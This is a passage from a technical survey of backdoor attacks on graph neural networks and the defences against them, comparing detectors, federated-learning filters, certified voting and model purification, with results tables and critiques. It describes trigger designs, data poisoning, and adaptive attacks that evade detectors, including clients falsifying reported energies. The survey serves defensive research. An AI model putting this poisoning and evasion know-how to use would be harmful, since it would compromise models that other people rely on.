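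2. Give each node the error $e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i - \hat m_i \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x_i - \hat m_i \rVert^2$, where hats mark reconstructions. The last term measures how badly a node matches its neighbourhood.
3. Mark the nodes with the largest errors, 3% of the graph by default. Unlabelled ones are suspected triggers, and CoGBD cuts their edges. Labelled ones are suspected poisoned nodes.
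4. Train the classifier with a loss that, as in RIGBD, lowers its confidence in the recorded labels of the suspected poisoned nodes. Nodes with larger errors should get a stronger push.

The published formula for the weights in step 4 has a minus sign that contradicts the paper's explanation of it. With a temperature of 0.5, the printed formula would give a node two standard deviations above the average error a suspicion score of 0.02 instead of 0.98. The sign is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method needs to correct it.

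CoGBD reduced SPEAR's success rate to zero on three datasets and to 7.3% on Pubmed, and kept clean accuracy within one point of the undefended model's. Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, the highest remaining success rate was 2.9%. On unpoisoned graphs, CoGBD's accuracy was also within one point of an ordinary network's.

However, homophily may not be what stops SPEAR. Without the homophily term, SPEAR's success rate on OGB-arxiv was still 0%, while DPGBA's rose to 79% and UGBA's to 54%. Against outlier detection, which also uses an autoencoder, SPEAR's success rate on the same dataset was 73%. One likely reason for the difference is that outlier detection only cuts edges in this comparison, whereas CoGBD trains the classifier to ignore the trigger.

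A defender who doesn't know how many nodes are poisoned also has no obvious way to choose what share to mark, and a fixed 3% makes the choice look easier than it is. On Cora, the reported detection rates for UGBA imply that CoGBD marked at least 117 nodes, or about 5% of the training graph. On OGB-arxiv, marking 10% raised GTA's success rate from zero to 24%.

The researchers offer a proof that any effective attack lowers the average homophily of poisoned nodes, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. For subgraph attacks, they assume that the similarity between a node and its neighbours falls by some positive amount, which is nearly the conclusion. For feature-only attacks, they assume that an attacker has no reason to make the rest of the change match the neighbourhood, but an attacker who knows about CoGBD does have a reason. In the example above, also raising the first two features,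 to give (3, 2, 3), brings the similarity back up to 0.76. The researchers don't test an adaptive attack of this kind.

### Triggers that look too much alike

DPGBA makes each trigger resemble typical clean nodes, but real nodes also differ from one another. SimGuard's designers measured the average cosine similarity between each trigger node and the others:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

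They counted only the trigger nodes that connect directly to a target. On Cora, nearly all of GTA's triggers had the same feature vector, and nearly all of DPGBA's triggers also shared one. UGBA's triggers varied more, because each is made to resemble its own target, but they were still more alike than clean nodes. Within most datasets, the triggers from each attack also had the same number of edges.

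SimGuard turns this into a detector:

1. Cluster the nodes by their features with DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups. By default, a group needs at least ten nodes.
2. Flag any cluster whose nodes all have the same number of edges, or very nearly. This protects groups of genuinely similar papers, which usually vary in how many citations they have.
3. Train an autoencoder on the remaining nodes and keep the 10% that it reconstructs best as a trusted clean set.
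4. Score every node by its average distance from the trusted nodes, sort the scores, and flag everything above the largest gap.
5. Train a second network by contrastive learning, which pulls clean nodes' representations together, pulls flagged nodes' together, and pushes the two groups apart.
6. Use that network to remove triggers from new graphs as well as from the training data.

Step 4 handles UGBA, whose triggers don't form tight clusters. The distance between $x$ and $y$ is the sum of their absolute differences divided by the sum of their absolute values. The UGBA-like trigger node (10, 8, 0) and its target (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but this distance is 16/20 = 0.8. An ordinary pair such as (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) has a distance of 0.5.

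Step 4 will always flag something, because even a clean graph has a largest gap. The tests don't include an unpoisoned graph, which would show how much this matters.

In tests with four attacks on six datasets, SimGuard restored the pre-attack prediction for at least 95% of attacked nodes. The CoGBD and PRAETORIAN papers don't report recovery rates.

The next table shows the results of three defences against DPGBA. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after the defence, then clean accuracy before and after, in per cent. Each column comes from a different paper, and no paper compares its defence with either of the other two.

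| Dataset | SimGuard | CoGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.3 → 0.9; 80.0 → 84.4 | 96.6 → 0.0; 82.4 → 84.7 | 94.4 → 0.2; 80.7 → 81.9 |
| Pubmed | 95.0 → 7.8; 84.1 → 85.4 | 99.0 → 0.0; 83.6 → 85.5 | 95.2 → 2.2; 83.4 → 84.1 |
| Flickr | 87.1 → 86.1; 45.6 → 45.9 | 100 → 0.0; 44.1 → 43.2 | 91.7 → 0.0; 43.8 → 43.6 |
| OGB-arxiv | 92.6 → 0.0; 65.1 → 66.3 | 96.8 → 0.1; 65.1 → 66.0 | 92.3 → 0.0; 65.5 → 66.1 |

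On Flickr, SimGuard restored the original prediction for 99.8% of the attacked nodes, so its result is not the complete failure it appears to be. Most of those nodes must have been in the target class before the attack.

The obvious adaptive attack against SimGuard penalises similarity between triggers while generating them. With SimGuard applied, the success rate of this attack was under 6% in eight of nine tests, which covered three penalty strengths on each of three datasets. On Cora, the strongest penalty also weakened the attack itself, which succeeded only 59% of the time with no defence.

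The exception is the medium penalty on Cora, where the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time before the defence and 81.8% after it. The paper doesn't discuss this. The same row gives a recovery rate of 94.8%, which is compatible with the 81.8% only if more than three-quarters of the attacked nodes were already in the target class. The other Cora results make that unlikely, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. If the 81.8% is correct, a fairly simple change to the attack defeats SimGuard on that dataset.

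Over-similarity results from how current attacks generate triggers, and a backdoor does not require it. An attacker could copy features from a different real node each time, as SBA-Samp does. That attack has been weak so far, but a better generator might produce triggers that are both varied and effective.

### Hidden features and outside influence

PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tries to measure the influence that any trigger needs to change its target's prediction. This influence must come from either a few very influential nodes or several nodes acting together, and PRAETORIAN gives every node one score for each possibility.

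The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder that hides a node's features and predicts them from the surrounding nodes. If $x_i'$ is the prediction, then

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^3}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. High scores are suspicious because real nodes are rarely so predictable. For the external-influence score, PRAETORIAN hides a node's features, reruns a classifier and averages the change in the class probabilities of the node's neighbours.

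CoGBD looks for nodes that are too hard to predict, while PRAETORIAN's internal score looks for nodes that are too easy to predict. Both can find DPGBA's triggers, probably because the triggers are too similar to one another. A trigger that recurs almost unchanged across a graph is easy for an autoencoder to memorise, even if it clashes with the node it joins. CoGBD's results on OGB-arxiv fit this explanation. It found every DPGBA trigger node when triggers had one node, but only 18% when they had five, presumably because the five could be reconstructed from one another. The attack success rate stayed near zero even then, because CoGBD found more of the poisoned target nodes.

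PRAETORIAN then combines the scores and repairs the model:

1. Run detection with each score separately. Weight each score by the number of poisoned nodes it finds times the number of trigger nodes it finds, and add the two.
2. Pass the combined scores along the edges, so that a high-scoring trigger raises the score of the labelled node it is attacking.
3. Rank the labelled nodes and cut the list at the largest gap within the top 10%.
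4. Group the nodes above the cut by label, and ignore groups of fewer than five. If no group is left, do nothing.
5. If one label remains, treat it as the target class. Continue down the ranking, collecting nodes with that label, until three nodes in a row have other labels.
6. Search around the collected nodes for triggers with scores at least as high.
7. Remove everything found and retrain, with a loss that lowers confidence in the target class for both the poisoned nodes and the triggers.

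PRAETORIAN reduced the average success rate of the SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks from 85.0% to 0.55% across four datasets. Average clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 67.9% for the backdoored models and 69.5% for models trained on clean data. On unpoisoned graphs, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr and an average of two or three in Pubmed and OGB-arxiv.

Both scores were necessary. On OGB-arxiv, using internal correlation alone left GTA at 96%, while using external influence alone left UGBA at 99% and DPGBA at 93%.

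PRAETORIAN located 91% of trigger nodes on average, but deleting them and retraining normally still left an attack success rate of 66%. Adding the counter-training in step 7 brought the rate close to zero.

### Does the attacker really face a dilemma?

The PRAETORIAN paper argues that an attacker who weakens one score must either strengthen the other or give something up. This assumes that a successful trigger detectably changes its target's output. The assumption is nearly certain to hold at test time, when the trigger has to flip a prediction. But PRAETORIAN examines the training graph, where removing a clean-label trigger may change that output very little.

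The next step is to divide the trigger's total effect into individual and joint parts. Suppose one trigger node alone raises the target class's raw score by 1, another alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 7. The individual effects add up to 3, so the joint effect is the remaining 4. This division is always possible because the joint effect is defined as the remainder.

It follows that at least one part must be half the total or more, here at least 3.5. This is also true, by the triangle inequality, but it concerns the trigger as a whole. An attacker can spread the individual effects over many nodes. Under favourable conditions, including no joint effects at all, the paper proves that some trigger node has an external score of at least

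$$\frac{E^2}{C\,D\,m^2}$$

where $E$ is the size of the individual effects combined, $C$ the number of classes, $D$ the node's maximum number of neighbours and $m$ the number of trigger nodes. With $E$ = 0.5, $C$ = 7 and $D$ = 3, the guaranteed minimum is 0.0013 for three trigger nodes and 0.000013 for thirty. Such a score might not stand out from those of clean nodes.

The argument also depends on the two scores tracking the two parts, and the evidence for this is only moderate. The researchers computed the exact individual and joint effects for 1,000 three-node triggers and compared them with the scores. The rank correlations were 0.66 for external influence and 0.61 for internal correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The internal score is the weaker of the two. It measures whether a node's features are predictable, but trigger nodes can work together even when their features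 are random and therefore unpredictable.

One adaptive attack exploits this gap by giving trigger nodes noise with 30 times the spread of the real features and using larger triggers or more poisoned nodes. On Cora, some versions kept a success rate of 80% or more after the defence, and some of these reduced clean accuracy only slightly. However, the attack inserts many strange nodes, which ordinary outlier detection would probably catch. PRAETORIAN's designers suggest checking for unusual numbers of edges or nodes, but they don't test a combined defence.

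The last claim is that hiding from both scores is costly, and most of the other adaptive attacks support it:

- A one-node, clean-label version of DPGBA on Cora hid well, and PRAETORIAN found only 26% of its triggers. But it succeeded only 54% of the time with no defence and 18% afterwards, not far above chance. The same change to UGBA kept its success rate at 92% before the defence, but PRAETORIAN found most of the triggers and cut it to 7%.
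- An attacker with a full copy of PRAETORIAN reached 98% before the defence and 0% after it. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped initial detection, and the third gave the trigger away. The attack also damaged the model, whose clean accuracy was 72% before the defence.
- Using weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time left a success rate of 0% in all five settings.

A very small attack might also evade PRAETORIAN, which acts only when at least five suspicious nodes share a label. On Cora, where most tests used ten poisoned nodes, raising that minimum to 11 left an average attack success rate of 46%. This result does not show whether a model would learn a reliable backdoor from only four poisoned nodes.

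Feature-only triggers are a clearer gap, and the paper doesn't test them. The external score measures a node's effect on its neighbours but not its effect on itself, which SPEAR relies on. Altered features should also be harder to predict from the surrounding nodes, which lowers the internal score. Both of PRAETORIAN's scores could therefore miss SPEAR, although its theory nominally covers changes to features.

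### Why RIGBD's results vary so much

In the RIGBD paper, the defence reduced the attack success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to nearly zero. The three later papers retested it, with very mixed results. The table gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy under RIGBD, in per cent. The second column names the defence whose paper reports each result.

| Attack | Paper | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
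|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA (random subgraph) | PRAETORIAN | 22.8 / 83.1 | 11.5 / 78.7 | 70.6 / 40.2 | 0.0 / 66.1 |
| SBA | SimGuard | 5.3 / 84.1 | 0.7 / 79.5 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 66.5 |
| GTA (fitted subgraph) | CoGBD | 9.7 / 84.7 | 2.3 / 84.6 | 0.0 / 44.5 | 0.0 / 62.7 |
| GTA | PRAETORIAN | 57.7 / 77.4 | 77.9 / 79.7 | 44.7 / 40.3 | 94.6 / 62.1 |
| GTA | SimGuard | 99.6 / 75.9 | 3.0 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 2.4 |
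| UGBA (similar to target) | CoGBD | 13.2 / 84.0 | 11.8 / 84.5 | 0.0 / 44.9 | 0.0 / 66.3 |
| UGBA | PRAETORIAN | 92.5 / 79.6 | 95.5 / 78.1 | 0.0 / 41.5 | 0.0 / 65.7 |
| UGBA | SimGuard | 3.1 / 78.1 | 97.0 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 0.0 / 64.6 |
| DPGBA (in-distribution) | CoGBD | 12.4 / 83.0 | 1.6 / 83.7 | 9.8 / 43.2 | 0.0 / 65.0 |
| DPGBA | PRAETORIAN | 75.5 / 81.9 | 95.9 / 78.6 | 85.7 / 43.8 | 61.5 / 65.5 |
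| DPGBA | SimGuard | 0.0 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 3.1 / 6.9 | 4.0 / 64.3 |
| SPEAR (feature-only) | CoGBD | 62.3 / 83.9 | 90.0 / 85.4 | 100 / 43.5 | 96.6 / 66.6 |

Seven of the SimGuard paper's results come from models that classified fewer than 7% of clean nodes correctly. Their attack success rates are low because the models lost their accuracy, so these results don't show that the defence works. The DPGBA entries for Cora and Pubmed are identical on every measure, including recovery, so one may be a copying error.

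The number of poisoned nodes explains part of the remaining variation. The CoGBD experiments poisoned 40 nodes on Cora and 160 on Pubmed, while the PRAETORIAN experiments poisoned 10 and 40, and RIGBD did far worse against UGBA in the smaller attacks. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both sets of experiments poisoned the same number of nodes, RIGBD stopped UGBA completely in both. The PRAETORIAN experiments also tested the effect of this number on one attack. RIGBD reduced UGBA's success rate to 0.4% with 40 poisoned nodes but left it at 92% with 10. UGBA's similarity threshold also changed between these two tests, so it may account for some of the difference. The effect still makes sense, because RIGBD flags the nodes with the least stable predictions, and a few unstable clean nodes can crowd out ten poisoned ones.

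Attack size cannot explain the results for GTA and DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, because both teams poisoned 565 nodes. The number of connections may matter for DPGBA, since each trigger in PRAETORIAN's tests on that dataset had three edges to its target, and random dropping seldom removes all three at once. GTA's 94.6% is harder to explain because its triggers in those tests relied on a single node. Differences in tuning or implementation may be responsible, and a shared benchmark with fixed triggers would help settle the question.

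## Detecting backdoors in federated graph learning

Most of the graph defences described so far delete edges, score nodes or explain predictions, so they need access to the graph. In federated graph learning, only the clients have that access. An honest client doesn't know whether someone has poisoned its data, and a malicious client has no reason to check for poisoning. The server has to decide whose updates to use without access to the graphs or the triggers.

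Clients' updates are also harder to compare than in image tasks. Each client may hold a set of whole graphs, such as molecules, or a piece of one large network. In both cases, honest clients' data can differ in structure as well as in the mix of classes, since one client may have a dense community and another a sparse one. A trigger patch in the corner of a photograph reaches the same inputs of every client's model, but a trigger subgraph can attach anywhere in a graph. Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, argue that malicious updates therefore do not align with one another, which makes them harder for filters to identify.

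### Splitting a trigger among clients

In a centralised attack, all malicious clients plant the same trigger. In a distributed attack, each plants its own, usually smaller, trigger. The attacker combines these triggers at test time, so no client's training data contains the whole pattern.

Xu and colleagues compared distributed and centralised backdoor attacks on three datasets and three types of graph network. The distributed attack generally had the higher success rate, and it became stronger as the share of malicious clients grew. In the centralised attack, fragments of the trigger could work as well as the whole, even though the training data had contained only the whole. A defender therefore can't assume that breaking up a trigger will stop it from working.

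Both attacks remained effective against the one defence tested in that study, and the centralised attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. A follow-up paper, *Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024), tested two defences and found that neither could eliminate either attack without affecting the main task.

It is less clear that splitting the trigger makes distributed attacks strong, because they may also involve more attackers. *SoK* (2026), which covers distributed attacks in federated learning generally, aims to separate these two explanations. The problem appears in a comparison by Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*. With random triggers, their distributed attack succeeded 40–63% of the time across six datasets, and their centralised attack 33–57%. To make the comparison fair,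 they equalised the total number of trigger edges, calculated as edges per trigger times the share of malicious clients. The centralised attack's shared trigger had six edges and each of the distributed attack's separate triggers had four, so equal totals require one and a half times as many malicious clients in the distributed attack. If both attacks instead used the default share of 20%, the edge totals were unequal.

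The random attacks may also have been weaker than those figures suggest. Yang and colleagues put triggers on all test graphs, apparently including those already in the target class. Four of the six datasets have two classes, and if such a dataset is balanced, a trigger that did nothing would have a success rate of about 50%. Their own attack, which fits the trigger's position and shape to each graph, was clearly effective, with success rates of 78–99%. Another 200 rounds of training on clean graphs barely weakened most of the backdoors with three- or four-node triggers.

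### A vote that a small trigger cannot overturn

Yang and colleagues responded with a defence for graph classification that accepts that the model has a backdoor. It divides each incoming graph so that a trigger can affect only some of the parts:

1. A hash function assigns each node's number to one of $T$ groups, and each edge to a group based on the numbers of its two ends.
2. The defence builds $T$ parts. Each part contains every node, but only the edges and node features of its own group. All other features are zero.
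3. The trained model classifies every part, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Changing one edge, or the features of one node, alters only one part and so at most one vote. Suppose class $y$ wins with $T_y$ votes and class $z$ comes second with $T_z$. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the result is certain to survive any

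$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y<z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if $y$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

For example, 30 parts of a Bitcoin graph might vote 22 to 8 for "licit". The lead is 14, so $m^*$ = 7. Seven changes could bring the vote to 15–15, and "licit" would win the tie because it is class 0. Eight could make it 14–16. A trigger that rewrites the features of four nodes and all six edges between them makes ten changes, so this graph has no guarantee against it, but a graph with a vote of 25 to 5 would.

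Certified accuracy is the share of clean test graphs that the vote classifies correctly and that are guaranteed to keep their label after a given number of changes. On the Bitcoin graphs, certified accuracy for 13 changes was 44% with 30 parts and 58% with 50 parts, and the largest number of changes that any graph could tolerate rose from 13 to 23. Ordinary accuracy without an attack was 73%.

More parts allow a larger margin, but each part contains less of the graph. A molecule in MUTAG has about 18 nodes, so when it is split into 30 parts, at least 12 have no node features. Votes from nearly empty parts carry little information about the molecule, which may be why certified accuracy was far below ordinary accuracy on MUTAG. Training the model further on such parts raised certified accuracy on the three sparser datasets but lowered it on the three denser ones. This extra training used graphs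 from honest clients, but the operator of a real server would not know which clients are honest.

The certificate depends only on the number of changes, so matching the trigger to normal data doesn't help an attacker. However, it covers only changes to existing nodes and edges. An added node appears with zero features in all $T$ parts and could in principle affect every vote. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all attach new nodes, so the certificate doesn't cover them. Renumbering the nodes would also invalidate the guarantee, because the hash depends on their numbers. The certificate also doesn't show that the winning label is correct, protect against triggers larger than $m^*$, or identify malicious clients.

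Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero, meaning that the vote put none of their triggered graphs in the target class. Between 92% and 100% of those graphs got their correct label. These results are excellent, but they were measured on triggers from the researchers' own attack and don't guarantee the same protection against others. The researchers did not test triggers designed to match the distribution of normal features.

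### FedTGE and the energy of a node

Wan and colleagues' method, FedTGE, is for node classification and tries to keep malicious clients out of the average. It gives each node an energy, calculated from the raw scores $f_c(v)$ that the model assigns to each class $c$:

$$E(v) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(v)}$$

A node with scores of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.07, while one with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 has an energy of −1.68. Low energy means that the model treats the node as typical. Each round has these steps:

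1. The client trains the model on its own graph as usual.
2. It makes artificial malicious samples by randomly adding and removing edges around its nodes and disturbing the features of those nodes and their neighbours.
3. It trains the model for a few more passes, ten by default, to lower the energy of the real nodes and raise that of the artificial ones.
4. It sends the server its model and a list of its nodes' energies.
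5. The server clusters the clients by these lists and excludes the group with unusually high energies.
6. It links the remaining clients whose lists have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and gives more weight to clients with many links and low energies.

In step 3, a poisoned client also treats its triggered nodes as real and trains to lower their energy. FedTGE can therefore work only if something keeps the energies of poisoned clients high. Perhaps their triggers resemble the artificial samples, which would make it hard for training to lower the energy of one while raising that of the other. Step 6 leaves open how to compare the clients' lists, since clients with different numbers of nodes have lists of different lengths, and the same position in two lists refers to unrelated nodes.

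The attack success rates in the table are 100% minus the share of failed attacks that Wan and colleagues report. The triggers had four nodes and random edges, 30% of clients were malicious, and each client held a community from a larger graph. CS and Physics are co-authorship networks, and Photo is a network of products bought together. The FLTrust defence compares client updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data.

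| Defence | Cora | Pubmed | CS | Physics | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 94% | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| FLTrust | 42% | 43% | 43% | 59% | 14% |
| FLAME | 45% | 47% | 34% | 42% | 11% |
| FreqFed | 62% | 90% | 62% | 92% | 32% |
| FedTGE | 44% | 33% | 28% | 42% | 5% |

FedTGE was the best of these on average, but it left a working backdoor on most datasets and performed about the same as FLAME on Cora and Physics. FreqFed, which had stopped every backdoor in its own graph classification tests, did little or nothing here. When Wan and colleagues plotted its low-frequency components, malicious and honest clients were mixed together.

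FedTGE doesn't need an honest majority because it assesses groups of clients by energy rather than size. With half the clients malicious, attack success rates ranged from 6% to 46% across the five datasets and two ways of dividing the data. Most of the benefit comes from excluding clients. On Pubmed, clustering alone reduced the attack success rate to 33%, and the weighting in step 6 made almost no further difference.

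These tests also included GTA, which still succeeded 2–45% of the time, but they did not include in-distribution triggers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that FedTGE cannot effectively remove poisoned parameters already in the model, which purification methods such as MultiKD and GBHINDER aim to do.

### FedLSG and a language model's opinion

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FedLSG*, tested a defence against all three of SBA, UGBA and DPGBA. Their method asks a language model which edges and clients look suspicious:

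1. Each client scores its edges by fixed rules. An edge looks suspicious if, for example, its ends have dissimilar features, belong to different communities or share few neighbours.
2. For the most suspicious edges, a template turns these statistics into sentences, such as a statement that the edge crosses a community boundary. A small model on the client then gives each edge a second score. The client trains this model to imitate a full language model on the server.
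3. The client combines the scores and reduces the influence of risky edges in message passing without deleting them.
4. A similar description of each client, compared with the others, produces a trust score that determines the client's weight in the average.

In the main experiments, 20 clients each held a community from a larger graph, and 60% of the clients had poisoned data. The table gives attack success rates. For RIGBD, every client had to run the defence on its own graph, because nobody knew which clients were under attack.

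| Attack | Defence | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | None | 92.4% | 93.5% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| DPGBA | FedTGE | 35.5% | 21.2% | 28.3% | 46.3% |
| DPGBA | RIGBD | 21.5% | 21.0% | 26.3% | 42.8% |
| DPGBA | FedLSG | 5.6% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| UGBA | None | 99.7% | 94.2% | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| UGBA | FedTGE | 19.7% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| UGBA | RIGBD | 15.7% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
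| UGBA | FedLSG | 2.8% | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SBA | None | 47.8% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBA | FedTGE | 12.6% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBA | RIGBD | 4.7% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SBA | FedLSG | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attack success rates were lowest under FedLSG wherever the defences differed, and its clean accuracy was never more than 1.1 percentage points below the undefended model's. SBA never worked on Flickr or OGB-arxiv, so its results there are not evidence for or against any defence.

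In-distribution triggers were not consistently harder to stop. FedTGE did better against DPGBA than against UGBA on three of the four datasets. This casts some doubt on the idea that its artificial samples work by resembling crude triggers, since DPGBA's triggers should resemble those samples least. FedLSG had most trouble with UGBA on Pubmed and DPGBA on OGB-arxiv. In earlier tests on a single, unpoisoned graph, DPGBA's triggers succeeded only 5.4% of the time on OGB-arxiv, so the 30.2% rate under FedLSG probably means that much of the backdoor survived. The UGBA figure for Pubmed is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues report 42.3% in a later comparison that appears to use the same setting.

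RIGBD kept attack success rates lower than FedTGE did wherever the attack worked, although it was not designed for federated learning. It can clean the data of every poisoned client, whereas FedTGE can only exclude or down-weight clients. However, RIGBD reduced clean accuracy by 2.5–4.6 points under DPGBA, compared with less than two points for FedTGE.

FedLSG's advantage probably comes from what it does on the clients, not from the server's trust scores. Leaving aside a factor that varies by round, a client with trust $\tau$ gets the weight $1 - \kappa(1-\tau)$, and the published settings include an "aggregation-level trust influence" of 0.08. If that is $\kappa$, a client with zero trust still has a weight of 0.92. Perfect detection of the 12 poisoned clients would then reduce their share of the average only from 60% to 58%. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the attack success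 rate stayed low even when all 50 clients were poisoned and the server had no honest clients to favour.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. It receives sentences that a template builds from graph statistics, not the text of the papers in a citation network. Replacing a model with 14 billion parameters by one with 0.5 billion raised DPGBA's success rate by only one point on Pubmed and three on OGB-arxiv. Removing the language model from edge scoring made the defence substantially worse, but a small classifier trained on the same statistics might do as well as the language model. Zhou and colleagues don't report that comparison.

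Adaptive versions of DPGBA and UGBA, which optimised their triggers against the whole of FedLSG, had only slightly higher success rates. The defence became weaker with more clients when the poisoned share stayed at 60%. Dividing the data evenly made the undefended attacks stronger, presumably because a backdoor learned on one client's data transfers more easily to clients with similar data. Non-IID data, which makes malicious clients harder to detect, can therefore also make their attack less effective.

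### When a client can lie

FedTGE and FedLSG both depend on information that the server cannot check:

| Defence | Triggers tested | What the server receives beyond updates | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified vote | Fitted to each graph, with no requirement to match normal features | Nothing | Nothing extra, since whoever uses the model can run the vote |
| FedTGE | Random and GTA; SBA, UGBA and DPGBA only in Zhou and colleagues' tests | An energy for every node | That clients calculate and report energies honestly |
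| FedLSG | SBA, UGBA and DPGBA | Each client's aggregation weight and, for comparing clients, summary statistics | That clients follow the procedure and report both honestly |

A malicious client can deceive FedTGE by calculating its energies from clean data or inventing low ones, and so avoid exclusion and gain influence. The server can't recalculate the energies without the client's graph. FedTGE's weights are proportional to $e^{-E}$, so if two clients have equally many links and report average energies of −4 and −2, the client reporting −4 gets 88% of the total weight.

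In FedLSG's published algorithm, each client calculates and uploads its own aggregation weight. If trust can change that weight by only 8%, a client gains little by lying about its trust, but it could also skip the edge scoring and train normally on its poisoned graph. Zhou and colleagues assume that attackers can alter a client's data but not its training. This is realistic if fraudsters create fake accounts at an honest bank, but not if the bank itself is malicious. The adaptive attacks on FedLSG were also limited to altering data.

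Clients also have to trust the server with information about their graphs. Per-node energies could reveal something about which nodes are unusual, and FedLSG's client descriptions include graph density and how evenly the labels are spread. Neither paper measures how much private information a server could recover from these numbers.

### An attack that finishes after training

*Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that gives a server less to detect. The attackers change the features of the poisoned training graphs to move them towards the target class without crossing into it, but keep the correct labels and the edges. They search for the final trigger only after training, when they have the finished model, so the method is partly a backdoor and partly an ordinary attack on a trained model.

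Liu and colleagues tested it on graph classification with about 10% of clients malicious, against three defences that examine updates: FoolsGold, Krum and Bulyan (a stricter relative of Krum). They scored each attack by combining its success rate $a$ with the model's clean accuracy $c$:

$$\text{score} = a \cdot c^{\,a}$$

This makes the results hard to interpret as success rates. A score of 0.50 could mean that every attack succeeded on a model with 50% accuracy, or that about 66% succeeded on a model with 64% accuracy.

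The clearest evidence comes from Gossipcop, a dataset of graphs of how real and fake news spreads. Krum reduced the scores of three earlier backdoor attacks, including GTA and the one by Yang and colleagues, to zero. The new attack scored 0.54, but NI-GDBA, which poisons no training data and acts only after training, scored 0.50. On NCI109, a set of chemical compounds, all five attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.50 under Krum. Much of the new attack's success against filters may therefore come from the search after training, which no filter on client updates can prevent. Dao and colleagues' tests of IBA suggested the same for images, since the attack still succeeded after a detector had flagged nearly all its updates.

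Liu and colleagues tested neither FedTGE nor the certified vote. FedTGE would need changes because it is designed for node classification. The vote should still apply, because its certificate does not depend on when an attacker designed the trigger. By default, the attack alters the features of a tenth of a graph's nodes and no edges. For an average molecule in Mutagenicity, that is about three changes, and a lead of seven votes would always survive them. An average protein in D&D has 284 nodes, so the attack would make about 28 changes, and a guarantee would require at least 56 parts that all voted the same way.

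## Purifying a model that already has a backdoor

Deleting poisoned graphs requires the training data, and filtering clients requires their individual updates. Someone who downloads a trained graph network from a public platform has neither, so they can only change the model's weights. The same problem arises in federated learning once a malicious update has entered the average, because excluding that client later doesn't remove the backdoor from the model. *GraphMU* (2024) points out that most graph defences work before poisoning and cannot repair a network afterwards.

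A defender who can't access the weights either, for instance because the model runs on another company's computers, can still process the inputs, but the backdoor stays in the model. *GraphProt* (Yang, 2025) filters anomalies out of each incoming graph and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on its subgraphs.

### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Fine-tuning a backdoored model, which means training it a little further on clean graphs, is the obvious repair but often fails because clean graphs don't activate the backdoor. Suppose a hidden neuron adds $a \cdot \max(0, z)$ to the target class's score, and $z$ is positive only when the trigger is present. On a clean graph the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to $a$ or to the weights that determine $z$ don't affect the loss. Their gradients are therefore zero, and fine-tuning never changes them. Real backdoors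 are less cleanly separated from the rest of the model, but clean graphs still provide only a weak training signal for removing them.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, using the PROTEINS dataset and GTA's triggers. The average attack success rate was 93.9% before repair. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning and after plain distillation (explained below), with clean data equal to 5% or 20% of the dataset.

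| Network | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 20% | Distillation, 5% | Distillation, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.4% | 63.4% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| GAT | 86.0% | 38.9% | 79.5% | 23.5% |
| GIN | 42.5% | 22.9% | 41.1% | 21.0% |

The lowest rates may mean that the backdoor was completely removed. PROTEINS has two classes and these models were about 70% accurate, so ordinary mistakes alone could produce a rate of about 30%. Purification clearly failed in the GCN results.

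More rounds of federated training don't solve the problem either. In *Fend for Yourself! Backdoor Purification in Federated Graph Learning*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked a model for 10 rounds and then trained it for 200 rounds with no malicious clients. The clean rounds had little effect on the backdoors.

### Knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model. Engineers first used it to compress large models into small ones. For a set of inputs $x$, the student minimises

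$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \sum_x D\big(T(x),\, S(x)\big)$$

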